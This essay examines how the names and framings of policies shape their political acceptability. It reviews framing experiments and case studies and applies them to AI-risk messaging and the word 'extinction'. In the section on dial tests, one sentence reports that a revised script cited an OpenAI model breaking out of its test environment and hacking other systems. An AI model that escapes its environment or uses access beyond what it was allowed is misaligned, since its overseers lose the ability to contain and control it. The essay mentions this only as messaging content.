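# How names and frames affect the political acceptability of AI policy, and what the word "extinction" does

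## What it means to frame a policy, and how the effect is measured

Framing an issue means presenting it in a way that emphasizes some considerations over others. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have studied framing for decades, usually by showing different wordings to different people and comparing their answers. It has become a practical question in AI policy because some advocates of regulation want to say openly that AI could kill everyone, while others would rather talk about jobs, children or security.

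Suppose a bill requires AI companies to keep a working means of shutting down their systems in a crisis. A senator could introduce it as the Human Survival Act and explain that a sufficiently capable AI might escape control and kill everybody. She could also introduce the same text as the AI Emergency Shutdown Act and talk about hospitals that depend on software nobody can stop. The companies' duties would be identical, but the name and explanation might change how seriously voters take the danger, how many back the bill, and whether they care enough to phone their representative. A committee chair who would happily hold a hearing on emergency shutdown might also not want to be associated with a bill about human survival.

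The two titles are labels, or names for a policy or a problem, and the two explanations are frames. These titles also do some framing, but a label and a frame can vary separately. The senator could, for example, keep the dull title and still give the speech about extinction.

Scholars also use "frame" for something in the listener's mind, which has caused much confusion. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes the frame in communication (the words, images and style a speaker chooses) from the frame in thought (what a listener considers relevant). A framing effect occurs when the speaker's frame shapes the listener's. In one of Druckman's examples, people's opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

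Equivalence framing describes logically identical options in different words, such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. Emphasis framing stresses different aspects of an issue, so two frames make different claims, both of which may be true. For example, people tend to support government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it means higher taxes.

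### The disease problem

The best-known case of equivalence framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option.

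Another group of 155 read about the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, and 78% chose the gamble.

Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as letting 400 die, and each gamble has an expected result of 200 survivors (one third of 600). A person may reasonably prefer either the certain option or the gamble, but it is not reasonable to switch just because the wording changes from "saved" to "die".

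Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for less than the one before. The word "saved" makes 600 deaths the reference point, so survivors are gains. Saving 200 lives then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, or v(200) > ⅓ v(600), where v is felt value, and the certain option looks better. The word "die" makes zero deaths the reference point, so deaths are losses. Then 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, or v(−400) < ⅔ v(−600), and the gamble looks better. People also underweight moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens both preferences.

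One objection is that the two versions are not identical. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better in the first version than in the second. When he added the word "exactly", the gap between his groups shrank to 16 points (59% against 43%). But his groups had only about 38 people each. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people in each group, and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" included.

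The effect seems to be smaller than originally reported. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reviews the replications, including one by 36 research teams that put the effect at between 53% and 67% of its original size. His own replication in autumn 2020 gave 1,000 Americans a scenario about lifting COVID restrictions and found a gap of about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications from that year did find the effect, so his result doesn't refute it but does suggest that it may depend on context.

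The choice between two wordings can convey information even when they are logically equivalent. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who reports that two thirds of voters favour a policy, when she could have reported that one third oppose it. Her choice hints at which side she is on, and a listener can reasonably take the hint.

Replacing "extinction" with "job loss" is emphasis framing. It is a much bigger change than rewording a single claim, because the two are different events with different victims, likelihoods and remedies. Someone could consistently want retraining schemes after a speech about jobs and a halt to AI development after a speech about extinction. If the extinction message does worse in a test, the word may have repelled people, or they may have understood the claim and thought it improbable. To isolate the effect of the word,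 an experimenter would have to keep the scenario the same and vary only the wording, for instance by comparing "human extinction" with "the death of every human being".

That kind of test is rare in political research. According to Brugman, about nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames. Some scholars want to abandon emphasis frames because they think nobody can tell how much of the effect comes from the framing and how much from the new content. Defenders reply that politicians and journalists do argue by choosing what to stress, so we learn little about politics from experiments that exclude it. The defenders have the better case for AI policy, as long as nobody treats a comparison between two arguments as a measure of one word's effect.

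### What a frame can change

Reports on polling often fail to distinguish four parts of a voter's response to the shutdown bill, though none guarantees any of the others. She may believe that AI might cause extinction, and she may support the bill. She may also rank AI high among the problems she wants dealt with, which political scientists call salience. Finally, she may be willing to act, for example by signing a petition or voting against a senator who blocked the bill.

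Even belief in extinction risk is hard to measure, and survey results can be cited to show that the public thinks the risk is high or low. In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was around 1%. An earlier survey by the same organisation offered verbal categories instead of asking for a number, and an estimated 66% of the public chose "not at all likely".

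Voters can believe a risk is likely even when the issue has low salience for them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of US registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, draw on earlier political science to argue that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions decide the outcome with little popular mandate.

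Elites here are legislators, officials, journalists, experts and company leaders, whose response to a proposal directly affects whether it succeeds. Political acceptability is how far both the public and elites will support or tolerate a proposal. A survey of voters measures only public acceptability. For example, a phrase could raise support for the shutdown bill by five points in a poll but also lead a sponsor to withdraw.

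Wording affects professionals too. Tversky and Kahneman saw the reversal in the disease problem among university faculty and physicians as well as students. Gaines reports Kahneman's later recollection that Tversky had also tried the problem on public-health officials, who showed the same reversal and responded with "embarrassed silence" when told of their inconsistency. But answering a questionnaire about a hypothetical epidemic is very different from handling a bill that a legislator must defend to colleagues, donors and the press, and none of these results shows how a legislator would respond to the word "extinction".

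### Split ballots, MaxDiff and dials

In a split-ballot experiment, randomly assigned groups receive different wordings of the same question, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. The disease problem has this design, and so does a classic experiment from the 1970s that Druckman recounts. Between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it, even though most people would probably agree that the two mean the same thing.

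The method is the best available for showing that a wording causes a difference, but it has limits. If two versions of a message differ in five ways, the experiment can't show which of the five caused the difference. If every group reads a message, the experiment shows which message did better, but not whether any of them changed opinion. To test that, one group has to read no message. Respondents also usually see the wording only once, without an opposing argument, and the effect may be gone in a week.

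Earlier questions in a survey can also change people's answers. In another old experiment, 36% of Americans agreed that the United States should let in Communist reporters. The figure rose to 73% among people who were first asked whether a Communist country should let in American reporters. Druckman treats this as closer to emphasis framing, because the earlier question brings to mind a norm of even-handedness. A poll that asks ten questions about catastrophe before asking about AI regulation has a similar problem.

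MaxDiff, also known as best-worst scaling, measures priorities. As Gleicher, Fontes and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Respondent Burden for Maxdiff Questions*, respondents see a series of short lists and pick the best and worst item on each. Analysts use these choices to rank the whole set. One of their surveys used seven lists of four options to cover nine aspects of how companies treat workers. Respondents cannot call everything very important, as they can when they rate items one at a time. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) includes a MaxDiff on the issues facing America. AI came 30th out of 40 in March 2026, though it was gaining importance faster than any other issue the firm tracked.

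However, a ranking doesn't measure absolute levels. Sawtooth Software, which makes survey tools, illustrates this in its guide *MaxDiff anchoring*. A person who never eats sugar can still name a best and a worst ice-cream flavour, and her answers may look just like those of an enthusiast who buys a tub a week. Similarly, the last-placed message in a MaxDiff on AI may still persuade many people, or the top-placed one hardly anyone. Anchoring partly fixes this by adding a question about whether an item matters at all. The marketing study *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity* adds that choices in a hypothetical exercise may not reveal what people really prefer. People can also find a political argument compelling without changing their minds because of it.

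Dial tests give the most detailed results but the weakest proof of a frame's effect. Participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a speech, so researchers can see how they react to each sentence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on tests held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The tests were part of focus groups, so participants could also explain their views in ways that percentages would not capture. For example, one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

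Engagious rewrote the script between the two rounds. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, all of whom run AI companies. The second replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment and hacked others. It also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Engagious credits the story with a sizable persuasive effect, and that may well be right. But Engagious made several changes at once and didn't randomly assign participants to the old or new script, so we can't tell from the dials how much the story contributed. Engagious also doesn't report the number of participants. Its findings are best treated as hypotheses to test in a split-ballot experiment.

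### Extinction in the AI debate

Three terms for the worst outcomes recur in this debate and differ in scope. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs or most of humanity's potential. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm short of extinction. Laws often define such harm by the number of deaths or the cost of the damage.

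Speakers and pollsters switch between these terms. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced its public warning about extinction in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity's future. A respondent could agree with that while expecting mass unemployment or a dictatorship, but no deaths.

That warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May 2023, brought the word "extinction" to wide public attention. It consists of one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to its preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was kept short to open up discussion and let those who shared the concern see how many others did. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton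 and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta.

The sentence frames AI by comparing it with pandemics and nuclear war, dangers that governments already treat as their responsibility. It proposes no policy, so a signatory could want anything from more research funding to a ban. Within days of its release, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, but cautioned that this agreement might not translate into support for specific measures.

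The language became stronger in 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) called the title self-explanatory. It predicts an outcome instead of describing a risk to mitigate, as the 2023 statement did.

The warnings of September 2026 came from inside the industry and soon reached people outside it. Early in the month, *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’* (Queally, 2026) covered a resignation. By 28 September, CNN had published *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), about parents who wondered whether their children would get to grow up.

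## The case that a name can decide a proposal's fate

Few people read bills, and most voters know a proposal only by its name and perhaps a sentence of explanation. A legislator may know little more when a reporter first asks about it. On the strongest version of the view that names matter, two proposals with identical contents can therefore meet different fates if their sponsors or opponents name them differently.

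Belief in the power of names can also stop a policy before anyone votes on it. According to The New Republic's *Just Don't Say The T-Word*, people in Washington widely accepted that the word "tax" alone made a carbon tax impossible to pass in Congress. That belief partly explained the momentum behind cap-and-trade, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute.

### How a name could change opinions

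A name can work by association. It reminds people of things they have met alongside it, often with some feeling attached, and they judge the policy partly by those memories. The textbook example is minced beef, which people rate more favourably when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". On the traditional account, which Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarise, "lean" has more pleasant associations, and shoppers who respond to it are making a mistake because the beef is the same.

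A name can also work through what listeners infer from the speaker's choice of it. Someone who describes beef as 75% lean probably thinks beef is usually less lean than that, so a shopper who doesn't know the usual figure learns something useful. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that psychologists had used too weak a test of whether two descriptions are equivalent. They call logically equivalent descriptions "information equivalent" only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. Otherwise the wording "leaks" information, and it can be rational for her to respond to it.

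McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that people in experiments often see nothing unreasonable in giving different answers to different frames. Arguments for and against consistency do little to change their view.

Suppose a senator names her shutdown bill the Human Survival Act. A voter who hears the name can infer that she thinks human survival is at stake, and that the bill probably contains drastic measures. The second inference would be wrong if the bill only requires companies to keep a working off switch, but it is sensible for someone who hasn't read the bill. Careful listeners would make such inferences as well as careless ones, which strengthens the case for taking names seriously. These inferences should matter less once people know what the bill contains.

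Finally, a name can show which political side the speaker is on. American opponents of the estate tax call it the "death tax", so a voter who hears that name learns something about the speaker's politics before hearing any argument. She may then take her own party's side without forming a view of what the policy does. If this were the main way names worked, a partisan name should move the two parties' voters in opposite directions.

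### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

One of the largest wording effects in American polling concerns help for poor people. In the General Social Survey, NORC at the University of Chicago asks whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on each of several national problems. Since 1984, it has randomly assigned respondents to hear different names for some items, so that some hear "welfare" and others hear "assistance to the poor".

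Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, combined 15 of these surveys, with about 29,300 respondents. The share who said that the country was spending too little was 43.7 percentage points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance to the poor". The gap stayed between 38 and 47 points in every survey, through two decades of argument over welfare policy. The public still liked the longer phrase in 2010, when two-thirds of respondents wanted more spending on "assistance to the poor" and only about one in ten wanted less, according to the Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?*

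Rasinski, in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, proposed that even small changes in wording can alter what people take a question to be about, which could happen to anyone. An older theory held that wording works by persuading people, so it should mostly affect those with little education or weak opinions. In the 1986 survey, the latest he examined, 23.5% of people who had attended college said the country spent too little on welfare, while 57.3% said it spent too little on assistance to the poor. Among people whose education ended with high school, the figures were 18.3% and 64.8%. College seems to have reduced the effect, but a gap of 34 points among the better educated is hard to attribute to ignorance.

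Smith had suggested in earlier work that the wording matters so much because "welfare" makes people think of wasteful programmes and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" makes them think of people in real need. This is plausible, but the two phrases also differ somewhat in meaning. Many Americans use "welfare" for cash benefits in particular, whereas assistance to the poor could include medical care, school meals or job training. A respondent could consistently want less spending on the former and more on the latter. Opinions on welfare spending are also tied to people's views of the two parties, while opinions on spending for the poor barely are. The 43.7-point difference therefore probably overstates how much renaming a single programme would change support for it if people knew its details.

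The other items in the same experiments show how unusual "welfare" is. The figures below, from Smith, are differences in the share of respondents who said the country was spending too little.

| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Standard minus alternative, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
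| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

"Foreign aid" and "assistance to other countries" also differed by less than a point, though one might expect "foreign aid" to be as unpopular a phrase as "welfare", so an advocate can't tell which words will matter from how they sound.

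The larger gaps in the table mostly come with differences in content. "Solving" the problems of the cities implies success in a way that "assistance" doesn't. "Halting the rising crime rate" includes the claim that crime is rising, which became plainly false during the 1990s. That wording's advantage over "law enforcement" was usually above 10 points until the mid-1990s and had fallen to 4.6 by 2004. Smith thinks the advantage may have shrunk because more people noticed the false claim, though he concedes that "law enforcement" may instead have become more attractive, and that neither explanation is easy to test. If he is right about the false claim, respondents were reacting to the meaning of the words as well as their sound.

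### A carbon "tax" and a carbon "offset"

Three psychologists at Columbia University tested how Americans recruited online react to the word "tax". Participants read about a policy that would raise the price of products that cause carbon dioxide emissions and spend the money on alternative energy or carbon capture. They then chose between a cheaper and a more expensive version of the same product, such as a flight from New York to Los Angeles that cost $345, or $352 with the charge. Half the participants read that the charge was a carbon tax, and the other half read that it was a carbon offset.

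In the first study, which had 245 usable participants, the parties barely differed when the more expensive product included an "offset". Republicans chose it 53% of the time, independents 49%, and Democrats 56%. When it included a "tax" instead, those figures fell to 13% for Republicans and 28% for independents, but only to 50% for Democrats.

The two descriptions in that study also gave different reasons for the charge. The tax would make prices reflect the true cost to society, and the offset would make the activity carbon neutral. So the researchers ran a second study, with 337 participants, in which the explanations were identical except for the word "tax" or "offset". The effect was smaller but still large: 58% against 26% among Republicans, 63% against 37% among Independents, and 64% against 62% among Democrats.

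This is the cleanest of the classic tests, because both versions specified the same use for the money and left open whether the charge would be compulsory. Even so, readers could have drawn on the words' everyday meanings, since taxes are compulsory and offsets are usually voluntary. A Republican who expected a "tax" to end up in the general budget, despite what the text promised, would have been making an inference about the policy's content.

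The second study also examined how the word had its effect, by having participants type their thoughts one at a time while they decided. It tested query theory, which holds that people make a choice by asking themselves a series of questions, and that the first question brings up more reasons than later ones because early answers interfere with later answers. As the theory predicts, Republicans who read "tax" tended to think of reasons for the cheaper ticket earlier than those who read "offset", and they listed more of them. The two groups' reported moods did not differ, so the word seems to have changed what people thought about more than how they felt, at least as far as a mood questionnaire can detect.

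In a third study, with 316 participants, the researchers told people what order to list their reasons in. When people had to reverse their natural order, the difference between the parties disappeared, which suggests that the order of thoughts helps cause the effect. But only 46% of the Republicans told to start with reasons for the taxed ticket did so, and the main analysis left out people who hadn't followed the instructions. The Republicans who remained may already have disliked taxes less than those left out.

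The results don't fit the idea that "tax" mainly signals a political side. If it did, Democrats would have liked the charge better when it was called a tax. Only about half of them chose it in the first study, so their support could easily have risen. They did list slightly more favourable thoughts under "tax", but the difference could have been chance, and they weren't more likely to choose the charge under that name.

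For anyone trying to pass a law, it matters more whether participants thought the charge should be compulsory. "Offset" did better on this too, but among Republicans and Independents the effect was much smaller than the effect on what they chose to buy. Only about a quarter of the participants in the first study were Republicans, or roughly 30 for each word, and nobody had to spend any money. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, since it appeared in more than one study, but the 40-point drop among Republicans in the first study is a poor guide to how a congressional debate would go.

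### "Global warming" and "climate change"

*"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) reports a split-ballot experiment with 2,267 members of an American online panel, run between April and June 2009. Respondents said whether they thought the phenomenon had been happening, on a seven-point scale from "definitely has not" to "definitely has". The researchers counted the top three points as belief.

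Among Republicans, 44.0% believed in "global warming" and 60.2% in "climate change", while the figures for Democrats were 86.9% and 86.4%. The gap between the parties was 43 points with the first name and 26 with the second, and a newspaper could have reported either as the state of American opinion. However, the share of Republicans who said the phenomenon was "definitely" happening rose only from 9.7% to 14.3%, so much of the increase came from less certain answers.

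Schuldt and colleagues attribute the result mainly to what each term brings to mind. "Global warming" makes people think of heat, so every cold spell looks like evidence against it, while "climate change" fits any weather. They add that "global warming" more strongly suggests human causes, which many conservatives doubted.

The researchers also counted pages on the websites of 26 think tanks. Nine of the 12 conservative organisations used "global warming" on more pages than "climate change", and ten of the 14 liberal ones did the reverse. Yet Republicans were less willing to believe in "global warming" than in "climate change", the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply following their own side's vocabulary. This suggests that conservative organisations preferred the term because it was easier to attack.

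The two versions of the question differed in more than the name. One described the idea that the world's temperature may have been "going up" over the past 100 years, and the other that it may have been "changing". "Changing" is the weaker claim because it also covers cooling, so a consistent person should find it at least as easy to believe. The researchers note that global warming and climate change are technically distinct, but they doubt that this explains the result, because educated people would be more likely to know the distinction and education made no difference to the effect. However, people don't need much education to understand that "changing" claims less than "going up".

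Schuldt and Schwarz returned to the subject with Sungjong Roh in 2015. The Real Good Center's *Some Chilling Findings About Global Warming Surveys* (2015) reported that their work again suggested survey wording accounts for some of Americans' apparent disbelief in global warming. But the 2009 experiment doesn't show that names decide the fate of policies, because it measured belief in a problem, and people who believe in a problem may not support a law to address it.

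### The market that senators called a betting parlour

Surveys can show that a name shifts answers, but evidence that a name has ended a real programme has to come from actual cases. The best-known candidate is the Policy Analysis Market, a research project that the Pentagon cancelled in July 2003, one day after two senators attacked it.

The project was a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if a certain leader falls from power. If traders will pay 50 cents for it, they are treating the event as about 50% likely, and officials can use the price as a forecast. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, had been funding work on prediction markets since 2001 because they had done well at predicting elections, film revenues and printer sales.

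Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped design the market, tells its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. The head of the company that ran the project chose the name because the plan was to forecast instability around the world and how American policy would affect it. Traders would have predicted military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries for each quarter. They could also have bet on combinations, such as what would happen to stability in Saudi Arabia if American troops left. The budget for subsidising trades was only $50,000, so the designers capped individual bets at a few tens of dollars.

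The website also showed a sample screen whose faint background included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea. Hanson calls these "colorful examples" of miscellaneous items.

On 28 July 2003 Senators Byron Dorgan and Ron Wyden, both Democrats, held a press conference about the website. In the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan calls the project a "betting parlor" and an "Internet casino", and Wyden calls it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". They also attack the official vocabulary. Dorgan objects that futures markets deal in commodities such as corn, and that without one this is just betting. Wyden complains that DARPA hid the programme behind phrases like "using market-based techniques for avoiding surprise".

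The senators' words spread at once. ABC's evening news carried an item that day with "Betting on Terror" in its title, according to *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*. *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004) recounts that the next day's newspapers denounced the market as "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque". Both phrases came from the press conference. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told a Senate hearing, "I share your shock at this kind of program", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*. By the end of 29 July the project had been cancelled, and Wyden was celebrating the end of the "terror market" in a press release, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003).

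If a name killed the Policy Analysis Market, it was the one its opponents gave it, not the official one. The official name was dull, though that may have hurt the project by letting Wyden present the name as a disguise.

There is good evidence that the hostile name at least partly caused the cancellation. Hanson writes that between the press conference and the cancellation, nobody from Congress asked whether the accusations were correct or whether the designers could drop the most offensive parts. He considers the central charge false, since the team had not planned to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. In Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003), he blamed the website's "unfortunate examples", which some senators "spun to betting on terrorism". The examples did not represent most of the market's content, but they made the hostile name believable. The speed of the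 cancellation also fits the view that names matter most when people know little else about a proposal.

But the senators were objecting to a real feature of the market. Hanson's list of planned contracts includes the number of Western casualties from terrorism, so a trader could have made money by correctly predicting more deaths. DARPA had told Congress in May that the wider programme might help to predict a biological attack on Israel, and KSL quoted it as saying that the market was meant to find new ways "to prevent terrorist attacks". Wyden explained his moral position to MSNBC (2003) by contrasting the market with trade in corn futures, which he considered "morally fine". A nicer name would not change the mind of somebody who thinks it wrong to profit from predicting a massacre.

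The designers might have rebutted some of the other objections at a proper hearing. Wyden warned that terrorists could use the market to raise money, which was unlikely with bets of a few tens of dollars. He also worried that they could use it to mislead the authorities, but the designers had been running laboratory experiments on price manipulation from the start.

The market also faced opposition because of the office that ran it. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to Ronald Reagan, headed the office, which was also responsible for a surveillance project named Total Information Awareness. Wyden had been fighting that project for months, and the Senate, though not the House, had already voted to cut off all of the office's money. The project had been renamed Terrorism Information Awareness, but this did not placate Wyden, who cited the new name at the press conference as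 a sign that its backers had not understood the criticism. Two months later the government cancelled all of the office's research.

The hostile name and the examples probably explain why the market was cancelled in a day and without a hearing, but not why it was vulnerable. With a blander sample screen, it might have lasted into the autumn or lost only the contracts on killings. It would still have needed money that the Senate wanted to withhold.

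The moral objection has outlasted the names. Two private companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, later built large businesses on what they call prediction markets, and some of their contracts concerned wars. Representative Levin said in a statement from Senator Schiff's office (2026) that people had wagered over half a billion dollars on the timing of American strikes on Iran. Politicians responded much as Dorgan had. Representative Ro Khanna wrote, "They call it a 'prediction market.' It's gambling" (quoted in Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*).

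On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill to ban prediction-market contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and individual deaths, which still has to pass the House. Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act, banning prediction-market wagers on war* (2026) gives its full title as the Discouraging Exploitative Assassination, Tragedy, and Harm Betting in Event Trading Systems Act. The sponsors clearly chose those words for their initials and thought the name would matter. The bill passed by voice vote, so there is no count of supporters and no way to tell whether the title won any of them over. But the sponsors also made sure that a company couldn't escape the ban by rewording a contract. Grigera Naón reports that the bill covers contracts that depend mainly on someone's death even if they never mention it.

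## The case that content, party and alternatives matter more than names

The sponsors of the DEATH BETS Act chose both its title and its contents carefully, but sceptics about framing think the contents matter more. They think people judge a policy mostly by what it would do, which party backs it and what the alternatives are, and that a name makes a large difference only when people know little about any of these.

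A sceptic can accept that "welfare" and "carbon tax" did badly in well-known experiments. But those experiments became well known partly because their effects were so large, and the participants heard no opposing arguments.

### What 138 experiments add up to

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined the results of 138 experiments on political framing and found that framing had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions. By the usual convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size puts the average member of one group above about 69% of the other group, instead of 50%.

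But the effects were small in the more realistic experiments, where people saw competing frames. A small effect is conventionally about a fifth of a standard deviation, which means the average person in one group would score higher than 58% of the other group. Effects on behaviour were negligible. If the senator finds a better title for her shutdown bill, more voters may say they like it, but not many more will probably phone her colleagues. Behaviour is hard to change with any kind of message, though, so this doesn't show that a speech about the bill's contents would get more people to call.

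These averages also don't isolate the effect of names, since most of the experiments use emphasis frames. Changing a label alone might typically have a smaller effect than the average, with "welfare" as a rare exception.

### When the other side answers

In 2004 the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault published experiments in which some people heard one side's frame and others heard both. The issues included a hate group's right to hold a rally and government spending on the poor. People who heard one frame moved towards it, while those who heard both tended to choose the side that fitted their existing values.

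Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing public opinion in competitive democracies*, tested more combinations of frames and accounted for how convincing each one was. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to leave people with moderate opinions. Most contentious issues have a strong frame on each side, so experiments with only one frame overstate what framing can do in a real dispute. A frame's quality also mattered more than how often people heard it.

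Suppose the senator calls her bill the Human Survival Act and its opponents call it the China Wins Act. A voter who hears both names learns that supporters fear losing control of AI and opponents fear losing the AI race to China. The names may roughly cancel out, leaving the voter to decide which danger worries her more.

Framing effects can also fade. Chong and Druckman reported in 2010 that when people receive competing messages at different times, the earlier arguments become harder to recall, and most people give more weight to the latest. The Journalist's Resource concluded that campaigns should communicate early, often and late. On this evidence, a clever name at the launch of a bill would have little effect by the time of the vote unless people kept hearing it.

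However, people in these experiments had to read whatever the researchers gave them. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let participants choose their own information about health-care policy and got the opposite result. Participants stuck to the opinions they had formed from the first frame and rejected later frames. That finding supports the view that names matter, because it implies that whoever names a proposal first has an advantage, at least among people who look for more information.

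### Following the party

A party cue is information about which party or politician backs a proposal. It can be a sensible shortcut for a busy voter. If she usually agrees with her party about regulation, she learns more about a bill from the party's position than from its title.

Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) tested how party cues and the strength of arguments affect people's opinions, both when party leaders were far apart and when they were not. Polarization made people rely more on their party's endorsement and less on the substance of the arguments. It also made them more confident in their opinions.

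Experiments during real campaigns are rarer. Bechtel and colleagues (*Reality Bites*, 2015) ran one during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration policy. Frames and party cues pushed voters further towards the side their party attachments already favoured, whichever side the frame or cue supported. The voters had presumably heard the main arguments many times by then, so a new wording in a survey could add little.

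A name can be a party cue. McKnight and colleagues, in *Who Gives a Trump?*, asked people at a volunteer tax-help programme how satisfied they were with the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, the American tax reform of 2017. Attaching the name "Trump" to the law made no difference to non-Republicans. It made Republicans more satisfied with the law, but only because it showed them whose law it was.

### The "death tax"

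The estate tax is a federal tax on large fortunes left at death. The Republican pollster Frank Luntz credited its other name, the "death tax", with changing the debate. The Tax Policy Center's *I was framed!* quotes his remarks from 2004. He said the public wouldn't support repealing the "estate tax" because "estate" sounds wealthy, but that under the new name, "suddenly something that isn't viable achieves the support of 75 percent".

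The National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, had tested the two names in 2002 by randomly assigning which one respondents heard. Good Authority's *Public Relations and the "Death Tax"* (2008) reports that 75% favoured repealing the "death tax", as Luntz said, but 72% favoured repealing it under its old name, the "estate tax".

The political scientist Larry Bartels looked for better explanations of support for repealing the estate tax in The American Prospect's *Unenlightened Self-Interest* (2004). He found that people who thought their own federal income taxes were too high were 23% more likely to favour repeal than those who thought they paid about the right amount, even after he allowed for ideology, party, income and views on spending. Almost none of them would ever owe estate tax. In a separate 2003 survey, half of respondents thought most families had to pay it, and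 another 18% didn't know.

Beliefs about inequality made little difference to support for repeal. Bartels looked at people who seemed to have every reason to keep the tax. They had below-average incomes, wanted more government spending, thought the rich paid too little tax, and disliked the growing gap between rich and poor, which they blamed partly on government policy. Of this group, 66% still wanted repeal. The dislike of inheritance taxes may also be much older than the campaign against this one. Good Authority cites a 1935 survey, taken during the Depression, in which 52% of Americans wanted no limit on how much a person could inherit.

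By the time of the 2002 experiment, however, campaigners had been promoting "death tax" for years, and Congress had voted in 2001 to phase the tax out. Someone who heard "estate tax" in the survey may well have thought of the "death tax" anyway. The three-point gap therefore measures what the name added in one interview, without any effect the campaign had already had on opinion.

A later experiment did find that names clearly affect support. Eric Schoenberg and Jonathan Westfall asked 1,241 US residents about a tax under one of five names, and told about half of them that only people with more than $5.5 million paid it. Schoenberg reports in HuffPost's *Death and Taxes* that "death tax" drew significantly less support than any other name. A second study suggested that people think it unfair to tax death. But telling people who pays had a much bigger effect than whether the description focused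 on the giver or the recipient. Over half of those told who pays favoured the tax, compared with a quarter of those who weren't. Schoenberg doesn't give the size of the name's effect, and he belongs to a group of millionaires who want to keep the tax.

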